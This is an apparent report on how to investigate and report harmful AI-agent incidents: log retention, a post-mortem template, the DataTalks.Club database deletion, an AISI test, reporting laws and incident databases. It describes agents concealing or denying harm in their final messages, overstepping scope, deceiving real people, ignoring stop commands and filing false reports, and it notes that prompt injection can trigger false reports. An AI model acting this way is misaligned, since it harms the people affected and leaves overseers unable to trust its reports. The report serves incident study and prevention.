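Some customers have contracts for zero data retention, under which the supplier normally does not store prompts and answers. A hospital or law firm has good reason to want this, because a stored copy could be stolen. But the deployer's own log is then the only full record of the session. Ezell and colleagues accept that a thorough investigation may be impossible under such contracts, and suggest that suppliers limit who can have them.

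Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30-day data retention for its most capable models, which it calls Mythos-class and which include the generally available Fable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks, such as sending hundreds of variations of a prompt until one works, become visible only across many requests. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can now use the Fable models with zero retention for a limited time, until they can move to a system that lets them hold the monitoring data in their own cloud storage.

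Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that a system OpenAI announced in August would send the company a narrow safety signal while preserving zero retention. Customers must set up storage they control.

Both companies designed these arrangements to catch people who misuse a model, not to help a customer reconstruct an accident. Customer-held storage might still help an investigator, depending on what it contains. But even a complete record of the model's inputs and outputs would not show what happened inside the email service or at a cloud host, which keep their own logs and delete them on their own schedules.

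A deployer should therefore keep its own record of any agent that can do something irreversible, for longer than it might take to notice the damage. After an incident, it should first stop automatic deletion and ask each outside service to preserve its logs. It should also note the session's identifier, which a supplier needs to find the right records. Filing a bug report may preserve another copy, since Anthropic keeps data associated with feedback for five years, but it also shares the material with Anthropic.

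A deployer can protect privacy by restricting who reads the log instead of deleting everything early. Anthropic's policy for retained Mythos-class data is a reasonable model. By default, none of its staff can read the conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and a log that they cannot alter records each access.

### Why the agent's own account is weak evidence

An agent's own account of what happened is not a reliable substitute for logs that are missing or hard to read. Wang, Alam and colleagues compared agents' final messages with the state of the files, mail and databases in their rebuilds. The final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash (57%) and in 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna (37%).

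Zhong and colleagues collected public reports of damaged files, and most of the agents in them also carried on as if nothing had happened. Right after erasing a file, one agent reported that no problems had occurred.

The researchers describe some of the agents as lying, which implies an intent to deceive that public reports can't establish. An agent may also leave out a fact because it missed it. For example, an agent that didn't notice its tests used the live database will report only that the tests passed.

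An agent's apology or "confession" is no more reliable. The agent can read its earlier tool calls, so it may correctly name the command it ran, but its explanation may not match what produced the command. An accusing question also encourages an apology and may contain the facts that the agent then admits.

| What the agent admits | What this can show | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| It ran a certain command | A lead, often a good one | The harness's and the service's logs |
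| It broke a rule | The rule was probably in the prompt when the user asked | Whether the rule was there when the agent acted |
| It panicked or was careless | Nothing reliable about the cause | Reruns of the harmful step |
| Nobody can recover the data | Nothing, unless the agent has checked every backup | The company that stores the data |

Summer Yue's agent is an example of the second row, and Replit's of the last.

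Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is better evidence than an explanation it gives afterwards, because it can't be a response to the user's complaint. But Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising a model for writing about cheating led it to hide undesirable behaviour, so a model may have misbehaved during a session even if its reasoning doesn't mention it.

### Borrowing from software operations and aviation

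Software teams commonly write blameless post-mortems. The writers assume that the people involved acted sensibly given what they knew, and ask what made the mistake easy to make. They do this partly to get good evidence, since an engineer who expects punishment has a reason to leave things out. It also leads to better fixes. Telling people to be more careful changes very little, so the team looks for a safeguard that works even when someone is careless, such as a separate test database.

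The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, the aviation method that Ezell and colleagues adapted, also covers causes beyond the last mistake. A post-mortem can use its four levels as a checklist: unsafe acts, preconditions, unsafe supervision and organisational influences.

Both methods need changes when a model made the choice. A model can't lose its job, so there is no need to soften the account of its decisions. If it used a credential from an unrelated file, investigators should record that plainly, and a supplier should not use "blameless" as an excuse to leave it out. The useful part of the method is asking why the action looked reasonable. Investigators would normally interview the engineer about that, but for an agent they have to reconstruct what was in the prompt.

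A model may act differently when it is rerun, even with the same prompt. Suppose an agent makes a certain mistake in one session out of ten. The chance that five reruns all avoid the mistake is 0.9⁵, or 59%. With 30 reruns, it is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Failing to reproduce a mistake in a handful of reruns therefore means little, and reproducing it once doesn't show that it is typical. The post-mortem should give the number of reruns, how many went wrong, and the model version and settings.

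Teams should usually start with fixes they can check directly. If a team removes the agent's access to the live database, it can check that the old credential no longer works. Adding a warning to the prompt is harder to verify, because the team needs many runs with and without the warning to tell whether the mistake has become rarer.

A model starts its next session without the lesson of an incident, which an engineer may remember for years, unless the harness supplies it. The list of changes should therefore not include an agent's promise to do better. The deployer may also switch to a new model a month later. To prepare for that, it can keep a reconstruction of the incident and rerun it before each switch. Wang, Alam and colleagues put the cost of running their replications on one model at $0.54 to $47, so price is not much of an obstacle.

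### A template

The following template puts these points in the order a reader is likely to need them.

| Part | What to write |
|---|---|
| Summary | What happened, in a few sentences, with no cause that the evidence doesn't support |
| Harm and who bore it | The effect and its size, including harm to people outside the organisation |
| Timeline | Each event with its time, time zone and source, starting with the hazard |
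| Authority and credentials | Whose credentials the agent used, what they allowed, and which approvals were active |
| Model and version | The exact model, the harness and its version, and the settings |
| Prompts and context | The instructions, anything compaction removed, and the last tool results before the harm |
| Harmful step | The first action that produced the harm, copied from the log |
| Causes | Each cause, the evidence for it, and whether the harm would have happened without it |
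| What limited the damage | Safeguards that worked, people who noticed, and luck |
| Recovery | What came back, when, and who restored it |
| Notification | Who learned of the incident, when, and from whom |
| Changes | Each change, with an owner, a date and a way to test it |
| Unknowns | What is missing, and who might have it |

The timeline can use the six moments from hazard to discovery, since starting at the harmful step would leave out most of what can be fixed. Luck needs an entry because a team that mistakes it for a safeguard will rely on it again. The last part is the easiest to leave out, but a writer who can't find the model version, for example, should say so, or readers may assume it didn't matter.

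### The DataTalks.Club deletion

DataTalks.Club offers free courses in data engineering and related subjects. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, has given two accounts of how it lost its database. He published *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* in his newsletter soon after the event, and a later interview with Rootly, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, adds several details.

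On the evening of 26 February 2026, Grigorev was using Claude Code to move another website to Amazon's cloud. He managed both the new site and the course platform with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud services from a written description. Terraform lists what it has created in a state file, and its "destroy" command deletes everything on that list.

The state file, which lists the infrastructure Terraform manages, was still on Grigorev's old computer. Without it, Terraform treated the account as empty and began to create a second copy of everything. Grigorev stopped it and asked the agent to remove only the duplicates. He then fetched an archive of the old Terraform folder and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the new state file with the old one. When the agent later ran the destroy command, Terraform was using the old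 file, which described the live course platform.

Here is the template, filled in from his two accounts.

| Part | DataTalks.Club |
|---|---|
| Summary | Claude Code ran Terraform's destroy command with the live platform's state file in place. This deleted the platform's servers, network and database, as well as the automatic backups. Amazon restored the database about a day later. |
| Harm and who bore it | Students lost access for about a day, while one course was in its final modules. Grigorev had a day of emergency work and a cloud bill about 10% higher. He reports no permanent loss. Gap: how many students this affected. |
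| Timeline | 26 February: work starts at about 10 pm; deletion at about 11 pm. 27 February: paid support from about midnight; Amazon finds a backup at about 12:30 am; platform back at about 10 pm. Gap: exact times, the time zone, and when the agent unpacked the archive. |
| Authority and credentials | The agent could run Terraform and other commands on the live account, with permission checks off. Gap: which credentials it used. |
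| Model and version | Claude Code. Gap: the model, both version numbers and the settings. |
| Prompts and context | Grigorev recalls telling the agent not to touch production and to show him a list first. Gap: the messages themselves, and whether that instruction was still in the prompt at the end. |
| Harmful step | The destroy command. Gap: the logged command and its output. |
| Causes | See the next table. |
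| What limited the damage | Amazon still had a backup that Grigorev could not see. He had not known about it, so this was luck. |
| Recovery | Amazon restored the backup, and Grigorev rebuilt the rest. One table alone had 1,943,200 rows. Gap: whether the backup included work that students had submitted since 2 am, when the nightly copy was made. |
| Notification | Grigorev contacted Amazon that night and later published his account. Gap: whether and when he told the students. |
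| Changes | Grigorev owns all of them: independent backups with a daily restore test, protection against deletion in both Terraform and Amazon's settings, a shared state file, and no Terraform commands run by agents. Gap: a completion date for each. |
| Unknowns | The gaps above. The session log, if Grigorev kept it, would fill most of them. |

Fortune (2026) calls a small setup mistake on the new laptop the root cause. That fairly describes how the trouble started, but the aviation levels show several other points where someone could have prevented it.

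| Cause | Level | Evidence | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent replaced the state file and then ran the destroy command | Unsafe act | Both accounts | The live platform would have survived |
| The state file was missing from the new laptop | Precondition | Both accounts | There would have been no duplicates to delete |
| Permission checks were off, and Grigorev let the command run | Supervision | Checks: the interview; letting it run: both accounts | Uncertain, because he might have approved it |
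| The new site shared the platform's Terraform setup | Organisation | Both accounts | The cleanup would probably not have involved the platform |
| The automatic backups disappeared with the database | Organisation | Both accounts | The deletion would still have happened, but recovery would have been faster |

Grigorev says the agent had advised him to keep the new site separate, and he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The session contains both good advice from the agent and a disastrous command, which is another reason to record all of it.

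His two accounts differ on whether the agent asked before running the destroy command. In the newsletter, it announces that it will run the command, and he doesn't stop it. In the interview, it asks first, and he thinks, "Let's nuke it." Either way, he did not know that the state file had changed, so he did not make an informed decision to delete the platform. But the interview version suggests that an ordinary approval request would not have saved the database, though one that listed the live database among the things to be deleted might have. The log would show which version is right, and whether Terraform displayed such a list.

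Tests have not shown how likely the mistake was. Wang, Alam and colleagues recreated the destroy command with an old state file and ran it in 12 sessions, half of them in Codex and Claude Code. None caused harm, but an error rate of one in ten would produce that result 28% of the time. The recreation also lacked the real conversation, including the failed attempts to delete the duplicates one by one.

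In the newsletter, Grigorev writes that the incident was his fault. In the interview, he again says he doesn't blame Claude, and that the real problem was a process that let it reach production. The point about the process is more useful to other people, because they can change a process. He also explains which precautions he has decided against. He still uses one Amazon account for everything, because a second would be too much work for one person. Every post-mortem should list such accepted risks, so that nobody later mistakes a decision for an oversight.

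### The UK AI Security Institute's report

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI models, published a much more detailed account in August 2026. *Incident Report* describes a test in which AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, so the results are weak evidence of how often products in ordinary use would behave this way.

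The agents' task was to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. Between 25 and 28 July, some agents targeted real people and organisations, sometimes by trying to deceive them. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs.

The report handles harm well by the template's standards, separating what the agents attempted from what they achieved. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though the report acknowledges some limited real effects. The volunteers who had to deal with the agents' messages and code might not call those effects harmless, just as Rob Pike objected to a friendly email.

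It also names the models and gives the number of runs for the two that misbehaved. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the out-of-bounds actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are rough at best, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and public instructions that later agents found and used.

AISI contained the incident within about an hour of the alert on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun up to three days earlier. A diagram that Willison reproduces from the technical report shows the most serious case lasting 34.5 hours. General security monitoring caught the incident through unusual network traffic, since AISI had no monitor watching the evaluation itself. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, Ollie Whitehouse of the UK's National Cyber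 Security Centre warns against relying on detection after the fact.

AISI names several contributing factors: persistent agents, a very hard task, open internet access, the lack of a dedicated monitor, and no instruction to leave real people alone. It also checks whether a faulty prompt explains the misbehavior. In some runs, the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without exceeding its scope. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed, so the faulty prompt cannot be the whole cause.

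The report has no such comparison for the missing instruction, and adding that instruction might not have been enough. When Wang, Alam and colleagues recreated the start of the Hugging Face incident with a rule against messaging other agents, 39 of the 50 agents that lacked a key still posted on the message board.

AISI is frank about what limited the damage. A human reviewer rejected the agent's code, and a suspicious member of the public opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI admits that several cases came close to causing more harm, and that preventing it depended on people being alert. The agents did not try to break out of their test environment, but they did not need to because they already had open internet access.

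AISI told GitHub before publishing, worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted, and wrote to other affected parties. It does not give the dates of these steps. It plans to control internet access more tightly, monitor each run as it happens, and check that every task has a legitimate solution. These changes match the causes it found, but the published summary does not list an owner or deadline for any of them.

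The main unknown is when the agents understood that their actions were real. Willison quotes the technical report as calling this uncertain. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, one agent wrote that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", but apparently still treated the developers as part of the test. If it believed they were, clearer limits on the task might help. If it knew they were outsiders and continued anyway, the problem is in the model itself. Investigators can't tell which from its written reasoning, but they might be able to by rerunning the test on a closed copy of the network, telling some agents that the people are real and others that they are simulated.

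AISI is still analysing the runs and intends to have METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, review the incident independently. METR will need the complete logs, including those from runs where nothing seemed to go wrong.

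## Reporting to authorities and public databases

An organisation often has no legal duty to send its post-mortem on an agent incident to anyone. Reporting laws apply to particular companies, systems or kinds of data, and those written for AI usually don't cover a firm that uses an ordinary coding or email agent. Voluntary databases collect some of the remaining cases, mainly those that are already public.

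### Legal duties in December 2026

| Law | Who reports | What | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | 2, 10 or 15 days | Formally applies, but the high-risk rules start in December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | Applies |
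| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Applies |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Similar to California | 72 hours | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| EU data-protection law (GDPR) | The organisation responsible for the data | Breaches of personal data | 72 hours | Applies |
| US health-privacy law (HIPAA) | Healthcare providers and insurers | Breaches of health records | Up to 60 days | Applies |

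The AI Act calls the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market the provider. It defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

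The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident resembles the OECD's definition of an incident but sets a higher threshold for most harms. Under Article 73, the provider must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement. A reasonable likelihood that the system caused the harm is enough to require a report. Before informing the authority, the provider must not change the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes.

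Article 73's start date is easy to misread because it comes before the sections of the AI Act that determine which systems are high-risk take effect. The amended start dates, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, keep 2 August 2026 as the general date and do not list Article 73 as an exception. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, postpones the sections that determine high-risk status until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

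Until then, Article 73 probably has almost nothing to apply to. For machinery, the Omnibus sets an August 2028 date for equivalents of several provisions, including Article 73, to match the high-risk rules, which supports this reading. Deployers' duty to tell the provider about a serious incident is also in a postponed section. Systems already on the market when the rules start will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

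The guidance is also unfinished. The European Commission (2025) published a draft that seeks to align the reports with the OECD's framework, but it had not released the final version as of July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

Article 55 currently matters more for agents. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. Their providers must report relevant information about serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The article has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers under it since August 2026.

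A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for this. A company that signs it commits to sending an initial report within two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as stolen model weights, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. It then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The code also asks companies to report any related patterns they have found, including data on near misses.

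Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus gave the AI Office wider powers over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Codex and Claude Code are built this way. The office can inspect the company's premises, demand access to the system, and order it to retain data. A retention order could preserve logs that the company would otherwise delete after 30 days.

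California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers of frontier models, which it defines by the amount of computing used in training. They must report four kinds of critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

- someone gains access to or steals a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
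- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. All but the fourth kind of incident require actual harm. Based on the published facts, the Medicare breach in Australia fits none of the four kinds, even though an OpenAI model ran commands on a government server.

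New York's RAISE Act is similar but shortens the deadline to 72 hours. It creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Developers don't have to report under it until January 2027.

Data-breach law is older and covers far more organisations. Under the GDPR, a personal data breach includes accidental loss or destruction as well as disclosure, so an agent can cause one by deleting a table of personal data. The organisation responsible for the data must notify the authority within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people concerned. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notification only for high-risk breaches, so a firm should check the current text when writing its procedure.

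### Three harms under these rules

The following three incidents are invented. In the first, a coding agent deletes the booking database of a small European car rental firm, and the firm recovers it two days later. In the second, an inbox agent sends a client a friendly email that the user never approved. In the third, a clinic's scheduling agent puts the health records of 600 patients in a public repository.

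| Law | Deleted database | Unwanted email | Exposed health records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | No | No | No, because a scheduling agent is unlikely to be high-risk |
| Article 55 | Probably not | No | Possibly, by the model's provider |
| SB 53 and RAISE | No | No | No |
| GDPR | Yes, if losing the bookings put customers at risk | No | Yes, to the authority and probably the patients |
| HIPAA, if the clinic is American | Not relevant | Not relevant | Yes |

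The deleted database resembles the PocketOS case. The rental firm's loss might count as harm to property, but the AI Act requires serious harm, and two days of disruption at a small firm is probably not serious enough. The GDPR duty to notify depends on the risk to the customers. If they only had to show a confirmation email at the counter, the firm may decide that the risk was low and just keep an internal record. If a software supplier held the data for the firm, as PocketOS did for its customers, the supplier would have to tell the firm without undue delay, and the firm would decide whether to notify the authority.

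Nobody has to report the email, but the GDPR could require a report if the email went to the wrong person and contained personal data.

The health records make the breach reportable in both Europe and the United States. An American clinic would have to tell the patients within 60 days of discovering the breach. Because more than 500 people are affected, it would also have to notify the federal health department within that time, and local media if more than 500 of them live in the same state.

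It is less clear whether the model's provider must report. The definition that Article 55 also uses includes harm to fundamental rights, and A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives privacy violations as an example of such harm. But the provider can report only incidents it knows about, and a clinic has no general duty to tell the provider about an incident.

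In all three cases, data-breach law is more likely to require a report than any law about AI. However, neither the GDPR nor HIPAA requires the report to identify an AI agent as the cause, so a regulator could receive hundreds of reports of breaches caused by agents without being able to count them.

### How the public databases differ

No one is required to report incidents to the voluntary collections, and their editors work mostly from published accounts. The comparison below draws on Kumar and colleagues, who built the newest of the four collections.

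| Collection | Main source | What counts as one record | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public reports, often news | An incident, linked to every report about it | Harms; autonomy and causes are optional |
| AIAAIC Repository | Public sources, selected by hand | An incident or controversy | Risk, harm, sector, system and governance |
| OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | News articles, grouped by software | An incident or hazard | Harm, severity, people affected and place |
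| Agent Incident Registry | 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, research and news | An event, campaign, coordinated advisory or vulnerability | The agent's role and autonomy, how the event began, which safeguards existed, and the evidence |

The OECD's common reporting framework is a form meant to let governments and companies describe incidents in the same way. It has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. Using it would make reports easier to compare, but it isn't a database of incidents and doesn't oblige anyone to submit a report.

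The totals in these collections cannot be added together because their records overlap and they count different things. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) combined the first three collections into 1,901 incidents. It counts one harmful event or continuous episode as one incident, including any later lawsuit or fine. It keeps two records separate when it is unclear whether they describe the same event, because leaving a duplicate is a smaller error than erasing an incident. Kumar and colleagues count a campaign once, however many victims it has. Under their rule, the screenshots that coding agents leaked from more than 300 organisations could be a single record.

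A record in the OECD monitor may not correspond to a single event. One entry, OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), covers a study of nearly 700 cases. The monitor also labels articles automatically, so coverage of the same research can receive different labels. In OECD's *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models* (2025), the monitor labels the subject a hazard in one explanation and labels an article about it background information in another.

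The Agent Incident Registry has the most useful fields for an investigator, but many of them are empty. In 390 of its 487 records, the sources do not show whether a safeguard worked. No record shows what access the agent's tools had. A better form would not fill these gaps, because the information is missing from the public reports.

### How 602 candidates became 487 records

Kumar and colleagues searched their 17 kinds of source and found 602 candidates. They looked for pairs that might describe the same event, using exact identifiers, shared sources or quotations, matching companies and dates, and similar titles. A person reviewed every proposed match. Merging removed 115 duplicates and left 487 records. They kept separate records for a flaw and a later attack that exploited it only if the attack had its own source and raised its own question about harm.

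Each record needs a working source and a word-for-word quotation that supports it. Another 52 leads lacked such support, so the researchers left them out of all the statistics. The quotation proves that somebody made the claim, but not that every detail is true. The researchers also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, so it has an interest in which cases they collect and how they label them.

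Of the 487 records, 184 (38%) involve realised harm. This percentage depends mostly on how the cases came to light. Harm occurred in 179 of the 202 records of failures without an attacker and observed attacks, but in only five of the 285 records of reported flaws and researchers' demonstrations.

If security researchers had published twice as many flaws and demonstrations, with the same small share involving harm, the registry would have 202 + 570 = 772 records, of which 179 + 10 = 189 would involve harm. The share of records involving harm would fall from 38% to 24%, even though agents had behaved the same way.

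A few prolific publishers can have the same effect. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 24% involve harm. That share rises to 31% without the website that supplied the most records, and to 40% without the ten largest sources. The registry is good evidence that a certain kind of failure has happened, but it can't show how often agents fail or whose agents fail most.

### Nearly 700 cases from posts on X

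Many people describe an agent's misbehaviour on social media without reporting it to a database. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, looked for such accounts in posts on X from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026, *Scheming in the wild*). It collected posts that mentioned AI and either suspicious behaviour or a strong reaction, and that included an image or a link to a shared conversation.

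| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that a cheap language model kept as possibly relevant | 183,420 |
| Posts that a stronger model scored at 5 or more out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

The 698 cases are "scheming-related", a broader category than scheming. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that differ from what the user or developer wants. A case counted as related if the evidence suggested either a conflicting goal or concealment, so disobeying an instruction could be enough. The evidence in most cases was moderate, and 516 scored 5. Only one case reached 8, in which an agent attacked Scott Shambaugh after he rejected its code.

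In a small test of 52 posts, the model's scores agreed with two human experts' combined scores about as well as the experts agreed with each other (0.77 compared with 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). But neither the model nor the experts could see what happened before or after a screenshot. The entry on Summer Yue's inbox, for example, describes an agent that ignored her commands to stop, but doesn't mention that compaction may have removed her original instruction.

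Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that some screenshots may be fake and that an ordinary error can look like scheming. They also searched only X, where programmers and AI enthusiasts are over-represented. They compare their data to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, in which patients report suspected reactions to medicines. Individual reports there may also be wrong, but a sudden cluster of them can still reveal a problem.

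The monthly count rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while the number of posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold. This makes general interest in the subject a less likely cause of the increase. But several new agent products, including OpenClaw, appeared during those months, and more people using agents would also produce more incidents.

The rise may not have continued steadily. 0dev's *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a repost of later figures from the Centre, gives 306 cases for July 2026, 94% more than in June. If those figures are correct, June had about 158 cases, half as many as in the month to mid-March.

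### METR's 44 incidents

METR used narrower criteria and had access to non-public material. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. METR collected them for a report on risks inside AI companies, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in that report.

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of the companies' models | 18 |
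| Anthropic's published reports on its models | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared a case anonymously | 2 |

METR scores each case on overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and on deception, meaning what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions. Each score has four tiers, based on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. The tiers range from behaviour within the bounds of the task to resistance to an active investigation or shutdown. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, then ranks the cases within each tier.

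Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. This is encouraging for investigators, but a case in which the agent concealed the evidence would be less likely to reach the list.

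These cases were selected in several other ways. METR judged more than 100 solutions in its tests to be cheating, but included only those that seemed most interesting after a quick review. It left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Nearly half the cases come from Anthropic, perhaps only because it published more detailed accounts. METR also acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

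The list also covers only agents that knowingly go beyond their task, so most of the database deletions would not belong on it. An agent that deletes the wrong volume because it misunderstands an identifier would be left out, however much damage it did.

### What a failure rate would require

None of these collections can show how often agents cause harm, because none includes the sessions in which nothing went wrong. A failure rate is the number of harmful sessions divided by the total number of sessions of the same kind, and only developers and deployers have that total.

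The count of public reports depends on three things:

reports = sessions × share that cause harm × share of harmful sessions that someone reports

If people ran three times as many agent sessions in March as in October, and users became 1.6 times as likely to post about a bad one, reports would rise by a factor of 3 × 1.6 = 4.8 without agents becoming any more likely to misbehave. That is almost the increase that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found.

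Anyone calculating a rate of harm must also choose a unit, such as actions or sessions. If one action in 10,000 causes harm and a session has 50 actions, about one session in 200 is harmful. The rate per action makes the same agent sound much safer. The rate per session is more useful to someone deciding whether to hand over a task, but the rate per action is fairer for comparing an agent that does short jobs with one that works all day.

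The sessions must also be comparable. An agent that can only read files will have a low rate of deletions, and that rate shouldn't be averaged with the rate for an agent managing live databases. A company that looks for damage only when a customer complains will report a lower rate than one that checks every session. Companies that publish a rate should therefore state what access the agents had and how they looked for harm.

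### Confidential reporting of near misses

Aviation has a system for learning from events that do not legally count as accidents. Since 1976, pilots, controllers and other staff in the United States have been able to send confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces aviation rules. NASA removes names from the reports, combines reports of the same event and warns the industry about hazards. If someone breaks a rule unintentionally and reports the event within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty. Accidents and crimes are excluded.

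A similar system for agents could spread warnings before a hazard causes serious harm. Another Railway customer lost a volume shortly before PocketOS did, but the warning stayed in a support forum. A shared system could have passed it to other customers and to companies with similar APIs.

Near misses are more common than disasters, and people may describe them more frankly because nobody has been hurt. The near-miss data in the EU code of practice doesn't offer these advantages, because companies supply it only alongside a report of a serious incident.

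Reporting every near miss could take too much work, because agents could produce far more of them than pilots do. A company that runs 100,000 sessions a day would have to write 100 reports a day if one session in 1,000 had a near miss. It would be more practical to ask for reports only when an irreversible action was one step away, and to collect counts of the rest.

Liability is harder to solve. A regulator can promise not to take away a pilot's licence, which is what pilots mainly fear, but it can't promise a software company that it won't be sued or lose customers. act legal notes that a report under the AI Act is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a customer's lawyer may still want to read it. American healthcare law offers a better model, since a 2005 statute keeps many reports to patient-safety organisations out of court. Legislators could give reports about agents similar protection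 while leaving the underlying logs available as evidence.

Confidentiality can also protect companies that ought to warn the public. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how, after a Reuters report on the German wiki, volunteers found more sites where agents had gathered. It also notes concern that AI companies disclose too little. A confidential system could give those companies another reason to keep such events quiet. Removing names may not help much, since only a few companies make the most capable models and a detailed report could easily identify one.

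The aviation model deals with part of this problem by keeping accidents out of the confidential system. If the same rule covered agents, any duty to tell victims or regulators would still apply. Services Australia would still have needed a direct warning about its portal. Serious cases may also need an outside investigator. METR argued this after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

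### Agents that report their own incidents

An agent could file a report as soon as something goes wrong, without waiting for a person to notice and find time to write one. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that an emergency response may need information within hours or minutes, while the AI Act allows between two and 15 days for reporting. The agent could also attach the relevant tool calls and the exact model version, which human reports usually lack.

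Agents' accounts of their own conduct are unreliable. In the rebuilt incidents, their closing messages often left out or denied the harm, so a system that relied on those messages would miss many of the cases it was meant to find.

Agents also raise false alarms. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a simulation of a small vending business, a Claude model decided to close the business and then tried to report the continuing $2 daily fee to the FBI as a crime. An attacker could use prompt injection to make thousands of agents file false reports, or to make one agent send confidential files to the reporting service. Even a genuine report might disclose a client's emails.

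It would be safer to rely mostly on the harness to detect and record incidents. It can detect certain events without relying on the model's judgment, such as a blocked deletion, a user's command to stop, or a restored backup. It could save the log on the deployer's own system and alert a person, who would decide what to send outside. The harness could also count every session, including the uneventful ones, and share only the totals, which would reveal little about any user and provide the session counts that every public database lacks.
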